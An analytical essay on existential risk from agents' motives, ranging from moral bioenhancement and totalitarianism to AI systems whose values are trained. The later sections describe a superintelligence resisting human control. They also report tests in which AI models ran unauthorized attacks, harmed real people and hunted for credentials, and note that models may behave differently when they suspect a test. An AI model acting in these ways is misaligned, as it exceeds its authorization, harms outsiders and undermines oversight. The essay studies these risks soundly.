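If people are morally unfit to handle powerful technology, they may also be unfit to handle a technology that changes morality. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) describes this as a problem of timing. If people write the rules for treatment before they are treated, the rules will contain their existing moral faults, but treating people before there are rules would be reckless. Persson and Savulescu call this the "bootstrapping problem" and consider it more serious than funding research.

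The problem need not be fatal, since flawed people also created schools, courts and constitutions, and later generations improved them. Persson and Savulescu hope for a similar process in which some moral improvement makes voters more willing to support reforms that lead to further improvement. But later generations could criticize their schools because the schools had left them able and willing to do so. A treatment that made people content with their government might also remove their desire to correct the treatment.

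The drugs tested so far would be more useful to a dictator than to a campaign to prevent extinction. If oxytocin increases loyalty within a group, he could use it to make his soldiers more obedient. If antidepressants make people more willing to accept unfair treatment, he could use them to discourage revolt.

Rakić and Ćirković argue that future totalitarian states could last much longer than earlier ones. Governments could eliminate private spaces with tiny surveillance devices and use genetic screening to exclude independent thinkers from important jobs. If rulers lived longer, their regimes might avoid the crisis that often follows a ruler's death. These changes could make a permanent worldwide tyranny more likely. Sparrow thinks any technology for shaping people's dispositions is much more likely to do harm than good.

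Among these writers, Rakić and Ćirković support moral bioenhancement if people choose it freely, and see it as a way to avoid both extinction and totalitarianism. Their version is much safer politically, but hardly any of the people who would destroy civilization would volunteer for it. It could do more for problems such as climate change, where millions of willing participants might make a difference.

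### How control and technology change values

People react when others try to adjust their values, though the debate so far has treated values as something that can be adjusted from outside. This reaction is the basis of Ćirković's Ye Wenjie effect, in which totalitarianism creates more people who want to destroy civilization. Ćirković stresses that the membership of this group, the "apocalyptic residual", is no more fixed than that of the richest 1 per cent. He thinks totalitarian rule can add to the group in two ways. Some people come to celebrate death and destruction, as in the Spanish Falangist slogan "Long live death!", and others become so disappointed that they despise humanity.

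Such a reaction could produce a vicious circle, but the number of extremists would not necessarily grow without limit. Suppose 1,000 extremists frighten a government into controls that radicalize another 500 people, those 500 lead to controls that radicalize 250 more, and so on. The total approaches 2,000. If each group led to a new one 90 per cent as large, the total would approach 10,000. The total would grow indefinitely only if each new group were at least as large as the last.

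Nobody has measured this ratio. Ćirković relies on Liu Cixin's novel and on political theorists such as Hannah Arendt. Even in the novel, Ye Wenjie's main collaborator is an American billionaire whose radicalism comes from environmentalism, not from life under a dictatorship.

History offers some support. The Egyptian writer Sayyid Qutb, whose ideas strongly influenced al-Qaeda, wrote his most militant book while imprisoned by Nasser's government. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, also spent years in Egyptian prisons. But both men held radical views before they were imprisoned, so it is hard to say how much prison changed them. Also, Egypt was a dictatorship but not a totalitarian state, and al-Qaeda did not want to end humanity.

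The people who came closest to wanting everyone dead mostly lived in much freer countries. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, and James Lee and the Columbine killers were Americans. A totalitarian government might stop such people early or conceal their crimes, so these cases do not refute Ćirković. They do make it unlikely that totalitarianism explains most of the residual today. The claim that oppression can add to the residual would be easier to defend.

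Ćirković recommends both limiting totalitarian movements and trying to deradicalize these people. His intuition is that those who turned violent in opposition to tyranny may be easier to help, because they began with a reasonable moral objection. The novel offers little support for this, since Ye Wenjie's hatred lasts long after the worst of her persecution.

New technology can change motives without anyone intending it to. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that scholars have concentrated on how terrorists might use AI and neglected how it might lead people to become terrorists. AI could disrupt jobs and weaken the authority of institutions, creating conditions that have often preceded political violence. The article offers this as a theory and does not measure new attacks.

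If the theory is right, the risk due to technology and the risk due to motives are harder to separate. Suppose an invention doubles the number of capable actors (E) and makes each one 20 per cent more likely to attack (P). The expected number of attacks rises by a factor of 2.4, compared with 2 if only E had changed. Someone who attributed the increase in P to human nature would overlook that the invention caused it.

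Better institutions can change motives too. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell recommend working harder to improve "social moral-epistemic resources", roughly the shared sources of information and habits of argument that people use to form moral beliefs. They point to new research on reducing bias and on the political effects of social media. They also warn that the recent trend of including more people in the moral community may not continue. Persson and Savulescu agree that progress can quickly reverse, citing the mass violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

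### Character and circumstances

Such sudden violence raises the possibility that behaviour depends less on stable values than on the situation people are in. Psychologists and philosophers who defend this view are called situationists. Their most famous evidence is Stanley Milgram's experiment from the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told ordinary men to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which the men did not know were fake. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the highest level. In a later version, in which two actors posing as participants refused to go on, only four of 40 men reached that level.

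The men in the two versions of Milgram's experiment were presumably much alike, so the difference in their behaviour came mostly from the circumstances. Adding two people who refused to continue reduced obedience more than any moral drug has improved behaviour. This is encouraging for the control of nuclear weapons, where a launch may depend on several officers. A system that lets officers see a colleague refuse might prevent more disasters than choosing slightly kinder officers.

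Character still mattered in Milgram's original experiment, because 14 of the 40 men refused to finish under the same pressure as the rest. Situationism is also less convincing as an explanation of someone who spends months secretly preparing a biological attack. A person who pursues the same goal through changing circumstances, with nobody giving orders, probably has a fairly stable motive.

For national leaders, P may depend heavily on events. Suppose a leader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a civilization-ending war in a calm year and a 1 in 20 chance in a year of severe crisis, and one year in 20 has such a crisis. About 96 per cent of the risk then comes from the crisis years. Halving the number of crises would cut the total risk by nearly half without changing the leader. A psychological test in a calm year could easily miss the danger, because it would measure how the leader behaves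 when there is little reason to attack.

### Mattering, changing and permission

Arguments about moral bioenhancement often fail to separate three claims: that values matter to existential risk, that people can change them in a chosen direction, and that it would be right to do so. Torres's comparison of peaceniks and psychopaths supports only the first. Values could matter a great deal even if nobody knew how to change them. In that case, the best response to dangerous motives would be to limit access to weapons and improve defences.

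Values clearly change, and upbringing, institutions and political events all influence them, but this does not mean that anyone can control how they change. Developers of AI systems can at least train and test many copies of a model before releasing it, whereas nobody can do this with a human population. The failed oxytocin trials and the possible backlash against control are therefore reasons to doubt that values can be set deliberately, even for someone who is certain that they change.

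Whether changing people's values is permissible depends on the method as well as the result. Persuading voters to care about future generations leaves them free to disagree, while secretly drugging their water does not. Harris and Sparrow could therefore object even to a treatment that worked perfectly. Conversely, giving oxytocin to willing adults may be permissible but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

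## AI systems as agents whose values are built

The distinction between agents and technologies is hard to apply to AI. The same system can be both, because its developers train dispositions into the technology they build.

Torres lists superintelligence among the agents that might cause an existential catastrophe, and criticizes scholars for usually treating it as a technological risk. Torres considers a limited AI system a tool for other agents, but one with at least human-level intelligence an agent that makes its own decisions to pursue its own goals. Like a human attacker, it would need a weapon, though it might be able to build one. Sotos also allows E, the number of capable actors, to include machine intelligences that have the means to end civilization.

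When a company trains a new AI model, it may change both what the system can do and what it tends to do, whereas a gunman can change his gun without changing his character. The company also decides how many copies to run. The power of the technology, the number of capable actors and the chance that each one acts (P) could therefore all depend on the same few decisions.

Torres's dividing line is too sharp for current AI, because a system that doesn't match humans at everything can still take harmful actions that nobody requested. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a wide spectrum between risks from humans and risks from AI, based on how much autonomy a system has.

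The distinction between terror and error also becomes less clear. Torres imagines a superintelligence that wants to eliminate human sadness and does so by killing everyone. The machine would be acting on purpose, but its programmers would have made a mistake, so the catastrophe would be terror or error depending on which agent one considers.

### If the machine's values decide the outcome

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody should build a superintelligence because nobody knows how to give it safe values. This kind of argument usually starts by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's ends, whatever they are. A very intelligent machine could then have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so the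 machine would have a reason to take resources from people and resist their control, and it would succeed if it were far more capable than humanity.

Such a machine could harm people without hating them. Torres quotes a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky wrote that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". On this view, human motives would hardly matter once the machine existed, and humanity's survival would depend on whether the machine valued it.

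Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, is unconvinced by the common objection that developers won't build machines with goals of their own, or will turn them off if they misbehave. Personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better with more independence, so companies have a financial reason to provide it. People may also come to depend on a system too much to switch it off. Governments have already given machines enormous power, as the Soviet Union did with Dead Hand, a system designed to launch nuclear weapons automatically if the country's leaders were killed.

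Each step of the argument is plausible, but the steps together do not show that catastrophe is nearly certain. A machine with somewhat wrong values could still care enough about people to leave them alive, or it could lack the power to defeat everyone who opposed it.

### If alignment leaves the main danger in place

Nielsen takes the danger of a rogue superintelligence seriously, but thinks that focusing on it has led researchers to neglect a larger problem. Much of their work is on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would provide, whether humans or machines used it. Even if every AI system had a P of zero, AI could still put civilization-ending technology in the hands of many more people.

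Nielsen's argument depends on the claim that a deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and semiconductors, but also to nuclear weapons. Developers could train an AI system to withhold dangerous knowledge, but armed forces, open-source programmers and rival companies would disagree about what to withhold, and some would build systems with fewer restrictions. He therefore calls alignment "intrinsically an unstable situation, ripe for proliferation".

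Alignment can also speed up AI development by making AI easier to sell. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It made ChatGPT much more polite, and Nielsen thinks the resulting commercial success helped start a race to build superintelligence. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, although he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

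Some evidence suggests that restrictions on AI systems are fragile. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model, which anyone can download and modify, to give far more help with dangerous biology. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models was an effective safeguard but might not survive further training. AISI has also found that some open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. If the same were true of more dangerous abilities, careful alignment by the leading companies might delay the spread of those abilities by only about half a year.

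*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares aligning an AI system to trying to make matches safe. People make their surroundings safer instead, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen wants similar protection against whatever AI helps people discover. In 2023 he had proposed a broader version of the alignment problem, in which the goal is to make markets and liberal institutions favour protective technologies over dangerous ones. His suggestions included a tax on the dangers AI creates.

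Those who put the AI's values first can reasonably reply that an aligned superintelligence might foresee that a discovery would be dangerous, refuse to pursue it and help to build defences. Nielsen answers that other people would still build systems with different aims unless one organization became powerful enough to stop them, a situation he describes as totalitarian dominance.

The second reply is harder to answer. AI systems that ran power stations, farms and robots might be able to kill everyone without inventing anything, just by no longer supplying what people need. Controls on dangerous discoveries would not prevent that. Nielsen treats a rogue superintelligence as a special case of his argument, in which the AI itself is the destructive technology. But unlike a match, a superintelligence has values, and whether it destroys anything depends on them.

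Nielsen's best defence is that he does not oppose keeping AI under control. He compares alignment to arm strength for an Olympic swimmer, who needs strong arms but would swim worse if they trained nothing else. Alignment work would do more harm than good only if it added more risk from people than it removed from machines.

The table shows how large that addition would have to be. Its figures depend on the assumptions that perfect alignment removes all the risk from AI acting on its own and that the two risks are independent. The last column shows how much the expected number of catastrophes triggered by people would have to rise to cancel the benefit.

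| Risk from AI acting on its own | Risk from people | Increase that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 4.1-fold |
| 10% | 10% | 2-fold |
| 5% | 30% | 1.1-fold |

The first row uses Ord's estimates for unaligned AI and engineered pandemics. Anyone who accepts those figures should support alignment work unless it would more than quadruple the danger from people. Someone who thinks people are the greater danger, as in the bottom row, should worry if alignment work speeds up dangerous discoveries even slightly. Nobody has measured how much it does. Earlier discovery adds risk only if defences do not arrive correspondingly earlier. Nielsen expects them to lag because new defences often depend on institutions, which change slowly.

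### Testing what an AI system tends to do

Researchers can give an AI model the same task many times, whereas historians cannot rerun a nuclear crisis with the same leader. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, attacked simulated targets without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack through software that other people relied on in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block such activity.

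These rates reflect ability as well as inclination, because they count only completed attacks. The models' abilities differ greatly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which AISI told models to break into a simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error made the task easier than AISI had intended. Still, the result suggests that a difference in skill could explain some of the gap between 29.2 and 6.3 per cent. The rate of attempted attacks, including failed ones, would be a better measure of disposition.

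The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also uncertain because the samples are small. The two percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. With that many runs, a model with Sol's attack rate would have had about a 5 per cent chance of completing no attacks.

AISI measured the chance of a much less serious action in a situation that it had designed, so even a precise rate would not be a value of P. To estimate P from that rate, a forecaster would need to know how often such situations arise, how often safeguards fail and how often the action would be catastrophic. If a copy of Astra met a similar situation 100 times a year and its safeguards missed one attack in 1,000, it would carry out an attack about once every 34 years. A test of this kind cannot show what share of those attacks could end civilization, which might be one in a billion or zero.

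The measured rate also depends on the details of the test. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the permitted targets clearer, Astra completed attacks only occasionally. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. A person who behaved like this might be reckless or might have honestly misunderstood, and the attack rate alone doesn't distinguish between these.

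AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may notice signs of a simulation and behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it assumes that nobody will be hurt. Unsanctioned actions have also occurred outside simulations. During a cyber test in July 2026, AISI found that agents had taken harmful or potentially harmful actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

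The OpenAI models rank differently in other tests. OpenAI says that in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, reports that one simulation recorded 34 serious violations by Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 by Sol. Astra's rate was about 1 in 1,600 tasks, hundreds of times lower than its attack rate in AISI's test. Both results could be right, since an ordinary office task may give a model little reason to attack anyone. But Astra also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol, so describing either model as simply safer would be misleading.

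By the same rule as for surveys of people, researchers would need about three million runs without a failure to conclude that a model probably misbehaves in fewer than one in a million. The median run by the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in the company-network test cost $168, so three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million. Shorter tests would be much cheaper, but a new version of the model could have different dispositions and need testing again.

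The runs would also have to include the situations that matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model will be reliable in other settings. AISI based its test partly on earlier incidents, and says that finding kinds of failure not seen in earlier models is still an unsolved problem.

### Copies with the same flaw

Sotos's assumption of independence is roughly reasonable for biologists in different countries but poor for copies of one AI model, which all share any flaw left by training. As with people, a shared flaw can make survival more likely than separate flaws with the same average danger would, but it weakens any safeguard that relies on one agent to stop another.

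Suppose five officers must all agree before launching a missile, and each has a 10 per cent chance of believing a particular false alarm. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all five believe it is 1 in 100,000. If five copies of one AI model replace the officers and always judge the alarm the same way, the chance is 10 per cent. Using five different models would help, but if developers had trained them on similar data, it would help less than it appears to.

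Copies of the same model do not always act alike. Astra, for example, attacked in fewer than a third of AISI's runs. Running more copies can make a rare action almost certain to happen at least once. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of ten copies would complete an attack in the situation AISI tested would be 97 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for Sol.

Whether a million copies of an AI system should count as one capable actor or a million depends on what would cause them to act. If they all reacted in the same way to the same event, they would be closer to a single actor making one decision. If each had the same small, independent chance of acting destructively on any given day, they would be closer to a million actors.

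Shared dispositions would also help an attacker. Sotos expects designed software to be less diverse than living things, which could make it easier to build a weapon against a civilization of machines. For the same reason, someone who found a way to make one copy of a model misbehave could try it on all the others.

Developers can also benefit from this similarity, because they can correct every copy of a model by retraining it once and replacing the copies. No single change would correct the 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who would each need to change their minds. But a faulty update would spread just as quickly, and developers cannot recall a model that other people have downloaded.

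### Does greater intelligence mean fewer errors?

Torres argues that greater intelligence does not necessarily mean fewer errors, so a superintelligence with good values could still cause a catastrophe by mistake. Torres also suggests that cognitive enhancement could reduce accidents. These claims seem to conflict, but both could be true if more intelligent agents make fewer mistakes at a given task and also attempt more dangerous tasks.

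The Castle Bravo nuclear test is a good example. Its designers underestimated the yield because they thought one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert. They were outstanding scientists, and less able people would not have made that mistake because they could not have built the bomb.

An AI system could also make more mistakes by doing more. If a new model made a tenth as many errors per task but completed 100 times as many tasks, it would make ten times as many errors in total. Speed could have an even larger effect. Yudkowsky calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would experience a year of thought every 31 seconds. If it made one fatal mistake in every 100 million years of its own experience, it would make one per century of ordinary time. Its P would be about 1 per cent per year, compared with 1 in 100 million for an equally careful person.

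This calculation probably overstates the danger, because a fast mind could spend much of its extra time checking its plans. Most fatal mistakes would also require actions in the physical world, which would not happen a million times faster. The calculation still shows that P cannot be calculated from the error rate per decision alone.

The tests of OpenAI's models neither confirm nor refute Torres's claim. Astra is more capable than Sol and committed fewer serious violations in one simulation, but completed more unrequested attacks in another. Neither test separates mistakes from deliberate violations. A better test would give both models equally difficult tasks with clear instructions and count how often each caused harm by misunderstanding the situation. Researchers would also need to know how many such tasks each model performs in a year, because people are likely to give more of them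 to a more reliable model.
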